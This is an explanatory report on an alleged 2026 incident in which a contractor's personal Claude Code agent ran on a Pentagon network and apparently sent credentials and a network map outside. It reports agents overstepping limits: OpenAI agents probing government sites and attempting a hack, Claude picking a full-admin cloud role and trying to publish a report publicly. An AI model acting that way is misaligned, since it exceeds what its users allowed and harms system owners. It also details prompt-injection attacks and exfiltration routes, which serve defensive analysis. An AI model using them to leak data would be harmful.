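# The report that an Accenture employee connected a personal Claude Code agent to a Pentagon network (October 2026)

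## What was reported, and on what evidence

On 29 October 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that an employee of the consulting firm Accenture had connected a US Defense Department computer system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The tool reportedly ran on the department's unclassified network for two months. During that time it appears to have sent the employee's login credentials, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED relied on anonymous sources. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, and the Pentagon does not comment on the status of its networks.

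The person in the story is an Accenture employee on a Defense Department assignment, whose name is not public. Headlines about an "Accenture contractor" are easy to misread because the contractor is Accenture itself. The company holds federal contracts worth more than $3.5 billion, nearly $605 million of them with the Defense Department, according to government spending figures that WIRED cited. Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) repeats these figures. Bot Mutiny is a small site that names no individual author, but it separates who claimed what more carefully than the larger outlets do.

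A second Accenture case was in the news that same month. On 6 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* that an intrusion may have exposed sensitive information about FBI employees. The bureau's cyber chief blamed a contractor for not applying an available fix. The case's only link to the Claude Code allegation is that both involve Accenture.

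### The tool, the networks and the information

A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the model responds with an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Software on the computer carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next action. This repeats until the task is done or the user stops it. Unlike a chatbot that suggests code for a person to copy and try, a coding agent reads files, runs commands and changes code by itself, within whatever rights it has on that machine. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. People use it through an account managed by their organisation or through a personal account, and the allegation concerns a personal account.

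NIPRNet (Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network) is the Pentagon's network for unclassified information. Staff and contractors use it for everyday work, including e-mail and web browsing. It connects to the public internet only through guarded gateways. *SBU IP*, a Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) service description archived in 2016, mentions controlled access points and a filter that checks the web addresses users request and screens the responses for malware. The details have surely changed since then, but the basic arrangement matches the 2026 coverage.

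Secret information travels on a separate network, SIPRNet, and top-secret information on another, JWICS. The same agency's *Secret IP* describes secret-level gateways from SIPRNet to other federal agencies, the intelligence community and allies, and requires customers to bring their own encryption devices. Cyberpresso's *An Accenture Contractor Reportedly Let a Personal Claude Agent Loose*, a summary in a security newsletter, calls both classified networks air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the open internet. So an agent that depends on an outside commercial service could work on NIPRNet but not on the other two. Nobody has alleged that this agent reached either classified network.

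The system reportedly holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that is not classified but that officials must by rule protect, and review before any release. President Obama created the category by executive order to replace a jumble of agency labels such as "For Official Use Only". It is very broad, and Cyberpresso's examples include critical infrastructure, nuclear submarine propulsion, and the exact location and quantity of radioactive material. No outlet reports that this particular system held documents on submarines or radioactive material, though a reader who skims the coverage could easily think so.

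### The reported sequence

WIRED's sources date the incident only to "earlier this year", so the chronology gives the order of events and a duration, but the only firm date is the date of publication.

1. The employee connected a centralised system, which several intelligence agencies use, to a personal Claude Code account. The purpose was to have the agent write and deploy code, that is, put it into operation.
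2. The employee gave the agent their own login credentials, so that it could write code and start cloud servers automatically. This gave it administrative access, meaning rights to change the system itself, and a way around the normal login controls, as Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, relates for the technology site The Next Web.
3. The agent wrote code and saved it into the system. Cyberpresso adds that it did so under the employee's identity.
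4. The agent needed the internet for its tasks. In reaching out, it appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to a third-party website.
5. After two months someone identified the agent and, in Bot Mutiny's summary of WIRED, patched the vulnerability. Accenture staff did not at first treat the matter as serious or urgent, according to the sources cited in 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary. Nor did the company at first tell the government, the sources say, although contractors have 72 hours to report such incidents.
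6. WIRED published the story, by its reporter Vittoria Elliott, on Thursday 29 October 2026. Chinese coverage gives the date as 30 October because of the time difference.

The summaries differ slightly. Constantin and Bot Mutiny write that the employee wanted the agent to start cloud servers, while Cyberpresso writes that the agent did start them. "Patched" is an odd word for disconnecting a tool that an employee had plugged in. It might mean that someone cut off the agent's access, changed the login process it had bypassed, or repaired something else. Antipov (2026), in *Один сотрудник, один агент, 2 месяца и административные права*, a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab, writes only that the discovery came after two months and a fix followed.

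If the agent ran for two months and someone found it before WIRED published its report, it started no later than the end of August 2026. It could have started as early as January.

### Who claims what

The claims in the story have different origins, and WIRED worded some of them much more cautiously than others.

| Claim | Who makes it | How firmly | Confirmed by anyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Accenture employee connected a Defense Department system to a personal Claude Code account | WIRED, from anonymous sources | As an allegation, without "appears" | No. Accenture rejects the allegations |
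| The employee handed over login credentials, which gave the agent administrative access | An anonymous source | Flatly | No |
| The agent sent credentials, passwords and a network map to an outside website | WIRED in its own voice | "Appears" | No |
| A US standards agency had earlier flagged that website as high risk | WIRED in its own voice | Flatly | Nobody can check it while the site has no name |
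| The agent ran for two months before anyone identified it | WIRED, according to Bot Mutiny; people with knowledge of the matter, according to 凤凰网 | Flatly | No |
| Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government | Anonymous sources | Flatly, but only about the initial response | No. Accenture says it met its obligations |
| Someone may now be able to log in unnoticed | An anonymous source | Conditional on a compromise of the outside service | No, and nobody claims to know of such a login |
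| Malicious code could pass from NIPRNet into a secret network | Jake Williams, a named expert | As a possibility | Not a claim about this incident |

The report relies mostly on anonymous sources, and it is hard to tell how many there are because the retellings switch between "a source" and "sources". In both Constantin's and Bot Mutiny's versions, a single source describes the handover of credentials and the administrative access, while more than one source says Accenture stayed silent. The central technical detail may therefore depend on one person's word. WIRED describes one source as aware of the incident and says the source is anonymous because they did not have permission to speak to the press. "Aware of" could describe an engineer who read the logs or someone who heard about the matter in a meeting. The fullest summaries mention no log, e-mail or internal report that WIRED itself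 saw.

According to 凤凰网, a source with knowledge of the incident said it was unclear what happened to the information after it went out, or whether the outside service still holds it. This makes the sourcing slightly more credible, because someone trying to make the story sound as bad as possible would probably not have volunteered that uncertainty.

WIRED describes the transfer, the most serious factual claim in the story, in its own voice but qualifies it with "appears". Cyberpresso notes that the cause of the transfer is unclear and that the reporting does not establish that an attacker exploited the flaw for which the website was flagged as high-risk. WIRED's account amounts to a probable exposure, meaning that data probably reached someone not entitled to it. It contains no finding of compromise, in which an attacker obtains the data, or of misuse, in which the attacker then uses it.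 凤凰网 notes that there is no evidence that hackers entered classified systems.

The connection is also better supported than the transfer. The agent could not have sent anything from the system without access to it, so the transfer is less certain even without WIRED's hedge. Using a personal coding agent is ordinary enough for a programmer in 2026. Someone could reasonably believe that an employee connected one and still suspend judgement on whether a map of NIPRNet ended up on somebody else's server.

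The two named experts explain what can go wrong in incidents of this kind, but none of the coverage credits either man with first-hand knowledge of this one. Williams is a former National Security Agency hacker who teaches at the security advisory firm IANS, and Matt Triner founded the Washington IT consultancy Hunter Strategy. Triner said an incident like the one WIRED described to him would "need to be reported". That is a reasonable opinion about a hypothetical, but it doesn't support the claim that the events took place.

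### Whether anyone has confirmed it since

Reports in English, Chinese, Ukrainian and Russian followed within four days, but those that give their sourcing all trace back to WIRED. Constantin writes that The Next Web has not independently verified the report. Antipov, writing on 2 November, had more time than the others but cites no source beyond WIRED's. No outlet appears to have found an independent source since then, and the Pentagon has not confirmed that an incident occurred.

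The wording changed as other outlets repeated the story. Collins (2026), *It’s 100 percent a national security threat*, ran on the site TechRadar on 30 October with a headline stating that the employee connected the agent, which "then sent data to a high-risk website". The headline dropped the word "appears" and opened with a quotation that is an anonymous source's opinion. A day later InternetUA's *Claude з правами адміна* (2026) took the story from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which had taken it from WIRED. It presents the transfer as fact, calls the map detailed, and says attackers can "now" work out how American defence systems fit together. Triner's point, in Cyberpresso's summary, was that a map could help an attacker find the most valuable targets. Readers who first see the story in one of these later versions will think the evidence is stronger than it is.

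### What nobody has published

Several basic facts are missing, and some of them would change how to read the rest.

The system has no public name. The coverage describes it as centralised and used by several unnamed intelligence agencies. An outsider therefore cannot look up who owns it, what categories of CUI it holds, or which contract the employee was working under.

The dates matter because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, a step that restricts defence use of its products. An agent that ran in January and February would have started before the label existed, while one that ran in July and August would have operated entirely under it.

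WIRED knows the name of the outside website but withheld it to avoid exposing the system further. That choice is defensible, but it means nobody else can look up the flaw, ask the operator what it received, or judge whether a coding agent would have had an ordinary reason to contact the site.

The model version is also missing. Claude Code is a program that can run different versions of Claude. Without the version and settings, researchers cannot recreate the setup and test whether the same agent, given a login and a similar task, sends the login anywhere.

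The most useful fact missing from the published accounts may be how the agent was discovered. If monitoring software flagged the outgoing traffic, a record of what left the network probably exists, and "appears" is cautious wording for something an investigator could check. If a colleague noticed unfamiliar code, or the employee mentioned the set-up in passing, the reported transfer may have been inferred from what the agent could have sent. The accounts fit either possibility, and they do not identify whether Accenture, the Pentagon or someone else discovered the agent.

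## What it means to give a coding agent one's own login

According to WIRED's anonymous sources, the employee gave the agent their own login, and most of the later events the report alleges depend on that step. Claude Code works through whatever access its user already has, so programmers do something similar every day without thinking of it as handing over their access.

### Where the program runs and where the model runs

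Claude, the model, runs on servers belonging to Anthropic or to a cloud company that hosts it. Claude Code, the program around the model, normally runs on the user's own machine, so the two exchange actions and results over the network. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the program sends the model the user's request and any standing instructions for the project. The program checks its permission settings before it carries out an action, then adds the file contents, command output or error message to the conversation and sends it back to the model. One request can set off dozens of these rounds.

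Whatever the agent reads leaves the machine. If it opens a long configuration file to find one line, the rest of what it opened goes to the model as well. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that the program encrypts this traffic in transit, which protects it from eavesdroppers but doesn't hide it from Anthropic. If the employee did connect the Pentagon system to a personal account, some text from that system almost certainly went to Anthropic's servers in the ordinary course of the work, even if the reported transfer to a third-party website never happened.

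The program also saves every message, action and result in a plain-text file on the user's machine, including any password that passes through the conversation.

Two limits of Claude Code matter more when it works on live systems. The model can only take in so much text at once, so the program summarizes older parts of a long conversation, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on can get lost. An employee who began by telling the agent never to touch the network settings could not count on it still having that instruction late in a long session. Claude Code also can't undo everything it does. It saves a copy of a file before editing it and can restore that copy, but it can't reverse changes it made to a database, a cloud account or a deployed service.

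### Permission prompts, and what happens without them

The user can stop the agent when it asks permission to act. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user can loosen these checks in steps, for example by letting the agent edit files freely or by permanently approving a particular command.

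Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that reviews each risky action before it runs. Its default rules block sending sensitive data to outside addresses, putting code into production, granting access rights, and printing a live password or key into the conversation. Bypass mode drops the prompts and nearly all the checks. Anthropic tells users to run it only in isolated environments without internet access, which are very different from a Pentagon system with live cloud servers behind it.

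Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Users who see permission prompts approve 97% of them, and about half of command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance.

Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so a contractor on a defence system might well read prompts more carefully. Still, the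 decline seems plausible for anyone who approves many prompts in a row.

Where the crucial mistake occurred depends on the mode the employee used, which none of the published accounts identifies. If the agent ran in Manual mode, the employee probably approved the command that sent the data out, perhaps without reading it. In auto mode, the classifier would have had to miss the command. In bypass mode, the command most likely ran without being checked.

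The default setting doesn't establish whether the employee had to approve the agent's actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for personal plans on 14 August 2026, and before that new sessions started in Manual mode. The agent started at some point between January and the end of August, so most of the possible start dates fall under the older default. But the employee reportedly wanted the agent to write code and start servers automatically, which is an obvious reason to turn the prompts off.

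### Whose rights the agent has

Permission settings limit what Claude Code will attempt but have no effect on which requests another system will accept. That system checks the credentials sent with a request, so a request sent with the employee's credentials gets the employee's rights. Anthropic describes the agent's reach in the terminal as "Any command you could run".

WIRED's source says the handover gave the agent administrative access. A login can't confer rights that its owner lacks, so either the employee was already an administrator of the system or the agent used the login to obtain further rights. The first explanation is simpler, and nothing in the coverage suggests otherwise.

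A typical entry in the system's logs records an account, a time and an action, so a server that the agent started looks like one that the employee started. By default, when Claude Code saves changes through Git, the usual tool for recording the history of code, it adds a line naming Claude as co-author, though the user can switch this off. The agent reportedly saved code into the Pentagon system. If it did so through Git with the default settings, that line may have been in the code's history for the whole two months, where any colleague could have read it.

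#### Getting past a card or a second factor

Defense Department staff and contractors usually log in with a smart card and a PIN. The card holds a secret key that never leaves it. When the user logs in, the server sends a random number, the card signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature.

The server doesn't repeat the card login for every click. After a successful login it issues a session token, a long random string that the browser sends with each later request. Any program that can read the token can usually send it too, and the server will treat the request as coming from the person who used the card. Cloud services work similarly, and their command-line tools often store temporary keys in a file. Programmers also create longer-lived keys so that scripts can run with nobody there to insert a card.

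These leftovers are common on a programmer's machine. Auto mode is meant to keep the contents of sensitive stores out of shared code, and Anthropic says these stores include SSH keys (used to connect to other computers), cloud credentials, browser profiles and command history.

WIRED's source may have meant only this by saying that the agent got around the normal login controls. The employee could have passed every control properly and then let the agent use the access that the login granted. But no outlet has described how this system's login works or what kind of credentials the employee handed over, so other explanations are possible. The system might have accepted a plain password, or an administrator might have made an exception for automated tools.

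The reported two-month run is weak evidence about what kind of credential the agent used. Session tokens tend to expire within hours or days, while a key made for scripts can last for months. An agent that worked for two months probably had such a key, or the employee kept logging in to renew its access. The employee may also have just opened Claude Code on most working days, which a source could fairly describe as an agent running for two months.

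### An example: deploying a small service

Suppose an employee wants a web page that shows whether last night's backups succeeded, and asks a coding agent to write the page, start a cloud server and put the page on it. The example is invented, but the Accenture employee reportedly gave the agent this kind of work. The table shows the example task done twice, once with the employee's own administrator login and once with a separate account set up for the agent.

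| Step | What the agent reads and sends to the model | What the employee's login allows | What a separate, limited account would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how the project works | Source code, settings files, written instructions | Reading every project the employee can open | Reading this project only |
| Find a place for the server | Lists of existing servers, network addresses and firewall rules | Viewing the whole cloud account | Viewing one area set aside for the task |
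| Start the server | The new server's name, address and settings | Creating, changing or deleting any server | Creating one approved type of server, up to a spending limit |
| Connect to the backup records | A database password, if it is in a file the agent opens | Reading any password the employee can read | Nothing. The server fetches its own password and the agent never reads it |
| Give the page access rights | The list of available roles | Granting any role, including full control | Nothing. A person assigns a role prepared in advance |
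| Test the page | Logs, error messages, some real records | Changing the live system | Changing a test copy, which a person then approves |
| Save the code | The changes and the project's recent history | Writing to the code under the employee's name | Proposing changes under the agent's own name |

Finding a place for the server is the most relevant step, given what the agent appears to have sent out. An agent needs to know what is already there to place a new server sensibly, so it asks the cloud service for a list of servers, address ranges and firewall rules. That list is a partial map of the network, and it can end up in the conversation without anyone asking for a map or anything going wrong.

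A broad login can do the most lasting damage when an agent uses it to grant access rights. Anthropic describes an incident in which one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The auto mode classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. If Claude had been using a limited account, the cloud service itself would have rejected the request, whatever mode the agent was in.

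Giving the agent a separate account has other advantages. Its key can expire when the task ends, and an administrator can cancel it without locking the employee out. The logs also list the employee and the agent under different names, so an investigator can distinguish the employee's actions from the agent's.

Giving the agent its own limited account reduces how much information leaves the system, but the agent still sends everything it reads to the model. If the Pentagon hadn't approved Anthropic's commercial service for this information, the agent would have sent it to an unapproved service even with a perfectly designed account.

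Someone also has to set up the account, which on a government system usually means requesting it. Using one's own login requires no request, which is probably most of its appeal. If the employee really was an administrator, though, they may have been able to create a limited account themselves.

### Personal and organisation accounts

The type of Claude account doesn't affect what the agent can do on the machine. It affects what Anthropic may keep, and what the employer can see and control. These were Anthropic's terms and settings in 2026:

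| | Personal account | Organisation's account |
|---|---|---|
| How long Anthropic keeps the data | Five years if the user allows training on it, otherwise 30 days | 30 days as standard. Some customers can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing |
| Use for training | Yes, if the user's privacy setting allows it | No, unless the customer agrees |
| Records for the employer | None by default, apart from the files on the user's machine | The organisation can collect usage records on its own systems |
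| Central control | The user chooses the permission mode | Administrators can set the default mode, and forbid auto mode or bypass mode |

Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes personal plans, including their use of Claude Code, from zero data retention, the arrangement under which the company keeps nothing. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, even if someone on a personal plan turns the training setting off, the company may still use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, including to train models for its safeguards team. Anthropic promises that, by default, it won't train on data from business customers or Claude Gov, its government product.

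In the reported incident, one privacy setting on the employee's personal account may have determined how long text from a Defense Department system stays on Anthropic's servers. The text could be there until 2031 if the setting allowed training, but otherwise Anthropic's normal retention period would have ended within about a month of each session.

Claude Code's default of deleting local records after 30 days also limits what an investigator could find. Someone who discovered the agent after two months and immediately checked the employee's machine might have found records from only the second month, unless the employee had changed the setting. Under an organisation's account, the employer could have collected its own records from the first day if it had set that up.

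An employer can attach rules to its own Claude accounts, but those rules don't apply when an employee signs in with a personal account. Claude Code also reads administrator settings stored on the computer, for instance in the Windows registry, so whoever managed the computer could in principle have blocked bypass mode for every account. They would have needed to expect someone to run Claude Code on it.

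#### What Accenture gave its own developers

Accenture had plenty of Claude accounts. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership that would make Claude Code available to tens of thousands of Accenture developers and train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it the company's largest deployment so far. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reports that a week earlier Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI to train hundreds of thousands of its workers on the business version of ChatGPT.

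This makes the personal account harder to explain. The employee may not have been among the developers with company access, or Accenture may have kept its company accounts away from defence work. In the second case, using a personal account would look more like a deliberate way round a restriction. The employee may also have used it out of habit, since many programmers pay for their own subscription and set it up the way they like. The announcement doesn't specify which staff on government contracts would get access, and nobody has reported the employee's reasons.

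A company account would have given Accenture better records and shorter data retention, but it would not have made the connection legitimate, because an employer can't approve a tool for use on someone else's network.

### A user, an agent or an attacker out of bounds

Incidents with coding agents come in at least three kinds, which call for different remedies. A user can exceed their authority by giving an agent access they had no right to give, while the agent does only what they ask. An agent can exceed its task by doing something its user neither asked for nor wanted. An attacker can steer an agent, for example through prompt injection, which is planting text that the model mistakes for an instruction. Headlines about a Claude agent inside a Pentagon network obscure these distinctions by suggesting that an AI system got in by itself.

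A clear case of agents exceeding their task became public a month before WIRED's report. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that its agents had interacted with the sites in unexpected ways. The agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI did not find that they had used the commission's credentials or accessed non-public information. Chief executive Sam Altman linked the disclosure to a review of how the company's agents use the internet during training and evaluation, so the incidents need not have involved an outside customer.

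The research lab Transluce separately found behaviour that went further. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, traced more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website in June. The agents appeared to come from OpenAI and seem to have been working on a question about school counsellors from a published test of web research. They tried a rudimentary hack, which failed, although judging by the traffic, the task had nothing to do with hacking. The investigators didn't have the agents' instructions or reasoning, so they inferred the task from the pages the agents requested, which closely matched the test question.

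OpenAI's agents had no login to the government sites and probed the limits of what the public can reach. In WIRED's account of the Accenture case, by contrast, the agent reportedly had an administrator's login from the start, and nobody alleges that it broke in anywhere or did work the employee hadn't wanted. If the employee chose to connect it without the Pentagon's authorisation, the employee exceeded their authority, and a better-behaved model would not have prevented that.

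The reported transfer to an outside website is harder to explain. It could have been part of the job, if the employee had asked the agent to use a service that needs a login and a description of the network. The agent could also have decided to do it on its own, and Claude has done similar things. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it. An attacker could also have caused the transfer. WIRED reports that the website had a flaw that could let hackers plant instructions for coding agents, although no source claims that anyone used it here.

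A full record of the session would probably settle the question, because it would show what the employee asked for, what the agent had read just before it contacted the website, and whether anyone approved the action. Accenture has not published one, and if the employee kept the default settings, the copy on their machine lasted 30 days.

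## How credentials and a network map could leave the network

A coding agent can send data out of a network by at least four routes, none of which requires an attacker. WIRED reports a transfer to a third-party website, which presumably does not refer to Anthropic's own servers.

| Route | Who receives the data | How it happens without an attacker | What an attacker could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the model provider | Anthropic, or the cloud company that hosts the model | The agent reads a file, and the contents go to the model | Little, because everything the agent reads goes there anyway |
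| A connected outside tool | The company that runs the tool | The agent puts a login or server details in a request to the tool | Text in the tool's replies that tells the agent to send more |
| A web request | The site's operator, and anyone who can read its logs | The agent searches for an error message that contains a server's name | A page that tells the agent to send data somewhere |
| Code or logs saved to an outside service | The operator, everyone with access to the project, and the public if the project is open | The agent saves a settings file along with the code | Text that tells the agent to save secrets where the attacker can read them |

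### Traffic to the model provider

Because everything the agent reads goes to the model, a password in a file it opens reaches Anthropic even if nothing else goes wrong.

Whether Anthropic received the login depends on how the employee gave the agent access. If they typed the login into the conversation, Anthropic received it immediately. If they logged in themselves and let the agent run commands that used the stored session token, the token may never have entered the conversation, because a command can use a token without displaying it.

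Speedscale, which sells tools for recording software traffic, captured what Claude Code sends and found directory listings and file contents in it. The folder where someone starts the agent therefore largely determines what Anthropic receives. A folder of server settings reveals far more about a network than a folder of web page designs.

Claude Code also sends out smaller amounts of data. Before its web-fetching tool opens a page, the program sends the site's host name to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist. An agent that used this tool on an internal page would therefore disclose the server's name. Speedscale traced other data to Statsig, an analytics service that OpenAI owns, and to the monitoring company Datadog. Anthropic says its usage statistics contain no code or file paths, so a password is unlikely to leak through them.

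The feedback command is a more serious risk. When a user reports a problem through it, Anthropic receives the whole conversation, including code, and keeps it for five years. The command can also open a public issue on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

Anthropic can keep a business customer's session for up to two years if it flags a breach of its usage policy, even when the customer has arranged for *zero data retention*, meaning that Anthropic otherwise stores nothing.

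### Tools, web requests and saved code

Programmers often connect coding agents to other services, such as a bug tracker or a cloud provider. If the service runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sends to it. A tool that sets up or tests servers may legitimately need an address and a login.

The coverage slightly supports this route. 凤凰网 reports that the transfer happened when the agent connected to external tools, and Bot Mutiny quotes a source who refers to "third-party software". Both suggest a service the agent was using rather than a page it looked up. But the first is a paraphrase in Chinese, the second is a two-word quote, and Constantin writes only that the agent had to reach the internet to do its tasks.

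Looking up a page also sends information. Programmers routinely paste error messages into search engines, and an agent that can't reach a database may search for an error message that includes the database's name and address. A request to a cloud service usually carries a key, so an agent that sends the request to the wrong address gives the key to whoever runs that address. Mistakes like these would normally leak a password or a few server names. It seems more likely that credentials, other passwords and a network map left the system in whole files, although small leaks could also add up over two months.

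Saving code to an outside service can easily send whole files out of the network. An agent may include a settings file that the programmer meant to leave out, and deleting the file later doesn't remove it from the project's Git history. Logs can also expose information because programs often print addresses, and sometimes passwords, when something fails. The Accenture employee's agent reportedly saved its code into the Pentagon system, which would not have sent anything outside. No outlet reports that it also used an outside code-hosting service.

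### What a "map" can consist of

A developer's ordinary text files can map a network quite well, even without a diagram. Teams often define their cloud servers in files so that software can recreate them. Such a file can list each server's name and address, what runs on it, and which other machines may connect to it. An application's settings usually include the name of its database server. A remote-login tool's configuration lists machines the programmer uses, often with the account name for each.

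These details reveal more when combined. Suppose one file shows that a web server can reach a certain database, a second shows that the database copies itself to a backup server every night, and a third names the machine administrators use to log in to all of them. Someone with all three files can draw a diagram of how these machines connect. The agent could also have drawn it, since programmers often ask coding agents for an overview of how a system fits together.

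The summaries describe the map differently. Bot Mutiny calls it a map of NIPRNet, Constantin calls it a network map, and 凤凰网 calls it information about the network's structure. An employee working on one system would probably have files about that system and its neighbours, so a map of all of NIPRNet seems unlikely unless the employee's job covered the network itself. A partial map could still help an attacker choose targets.

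### What NIST's "high risk" flag can mean

WIRED reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had identified the website as high risk because of a flaw. No outlet identifies the NIST document. The obvious candidate for the source is NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which lists software flaws rather than dangerous websites, though the website may belong to a product with an entry there. The flag could also have come from a centre at NIST that tests AI models.

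Each entry in the database has a number from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a shared catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws. NIST adds details to some of these records, such as a list of affected products and a severity score. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated High, and higher scores are rated Critical.

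CyberDefenders' *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* explains that assessors consider how much access an attacker needs beforehand, whether a victim has to do something such as click a link, and what a successful attack would do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. The score therefore measures how bad an attack could be, not whether anyone has attempted one. In NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, NIST says that it scores only the innate characteristics of a flaw and that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". If WIRED's "high risk" loosely paraphrases a High severity rating, it treats severity as risk, which NIST warns against.

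The rating might not be NIST's own, because NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer routinely score a flaw that the submitting organisation had already scored. When NIST does score a flaw and the software's maker has withheld details, it assumes the worst case, so a flaw with no published details gets a 10.0.

High ratings are also common. Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* shows that about 40% of recorded flaws are rated High and another 15% Critical. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000 by mid-November. If the usual share holds, about 40,000 of them are rated High.

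Well-known companies get top scores too. 脆弱性ウォッチ's *2026年12月2日の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese listing of new entries, includes a flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with a score of 10.0. A stranger could exploit it through a specially written bug report on GitHub. Nobody would conclude from this that Google's website is malicious or that hackers have broken into it. The flaw affects only versions from before 12 May 2026, so the listing describes a problem that users of newer versions no longer have. Of the 523 flaws listed that day, 85 were Critical, and the site marks none as having been exploited. (The example illustrates the scoring and has no known connection to WIRED's unnamed website.)

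The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a more informative list, a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. SC Media, a security news site, reports that NIST now gives those flaws priority. No outlet reports that the website's flaw is in the catalogue, and an entry would mean only that attackers had used the flaw somewhere. Someone would need evidence from the website itself to establish that it was breached, and evidence about its operator to call it malicious.

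### Prompt injection and how often it works

The flaw that WIRED describes could let hackers inject instructions into a coding agent and steal credentials. Prompt injection is possible because a model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on in a single stream of text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains that the model has no reliable way to tell them apart. A sentence in a web page or a bug report can therefore have the same effect as a request from the user. Training makes models better at ignoring injected instructions, but it hasn't solved the problem.

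Researchers have extracted credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot while the agents were doing automated work on GitHub, according to Nakibly and Babo's summary of earlier work. They used only the titles of proposed code changes and comments on issues, which outsiders can write. In another case, an agent connected to GitHub through an add-on tool read a malicious public issue and leaked the contents of private projects.

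Measured success rates for attacks vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports some of the highest. The researchers ran 314 test attacks against the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot in five real codebases, and between 41% and 84% succeeded. The tools used models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both date from 2025 and are much less capable than those available in 2026.

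*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for 13 models. In the coding scenarios, 2.51% of attempts succeeded. Across all scenarios, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound because participants could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would rarely know so much. But in most scenarios, an attack counted as a failure if the agent mentioned the harmful action in its answer to the user. A low success rate per attempt is also only somewhat reassuring when attackers can keep trying. Attacks had the lowest success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, but participants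 still succeeded against it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The program around the model also makes a difference. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents by planting instructions in project files and then giving the agents ordinary jobs, such as running the project's tests. Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 followed the planted instructions in about 3% to 14% of runs, depending on the job and the wording of the request. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, followed them in about 10% to 51%. GPT-5.4, one of the two models tested in Codex, followed them much less often in a different program, OpenCode, where the rate never exceeded 18%.

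The user's wording also affected how often Claude Code warned them. When the researchers asked it to set up a project, it alerted the user to the planted text in 39% of runs with a plain request, but in only about 14% of runs with vaguer ones. Someone who gives an agent vague instructions and leaves it to work may therefore get fewer warnings.

Attacks seem to be rare, at least on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents and found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. They replayed all 43 against five recent models, with simulated tools so that the attacks could do no damage. Three Claude models and one OpenAI model followed none of them, while a small, fast OpenAI model followed 8 (19%). The search covered only hidden text on one public platform, so it would have missed instructions written in plain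 view or planted on another website.

Given these figures, an attack could explain the reported transfer, but it isn't the most likely explanation. Someone would have had to plant instructions, and the agent would have had to read and follow them. The agent could have sent too much information to a tool it was using without any of that happening. The known flaw in the website makes an attack somewhat more likely, and the agent would have had many chances to read hostile text during two months of work. Nobody can say which of the measured rates comes closest without knowing the model version.

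In WIRED's account, the data went to the flagged website itself, which also doesn't fit an attack neatly. An attacker who plants text on a website usually wants the stolen data sent to an address of their own. In two of the attacks that worked in Nakibly and Babo's replay, the small model tried to send data to an address like that. An attacker who could read what the flagged website received might have arranged for the data to go there, but it would also go there if the agent were simply using the website for its work.

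### Exposure, compromise and misuse

Establishing an exposure, a compromise or misuse would take different evidence in each case.

| | What it would mean here | What the coverage supports | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The website's operator received the credentials, passwords or map | WIRED reports that this "appears" to have happened | Records of outgoing traffic, or the website's own logs |
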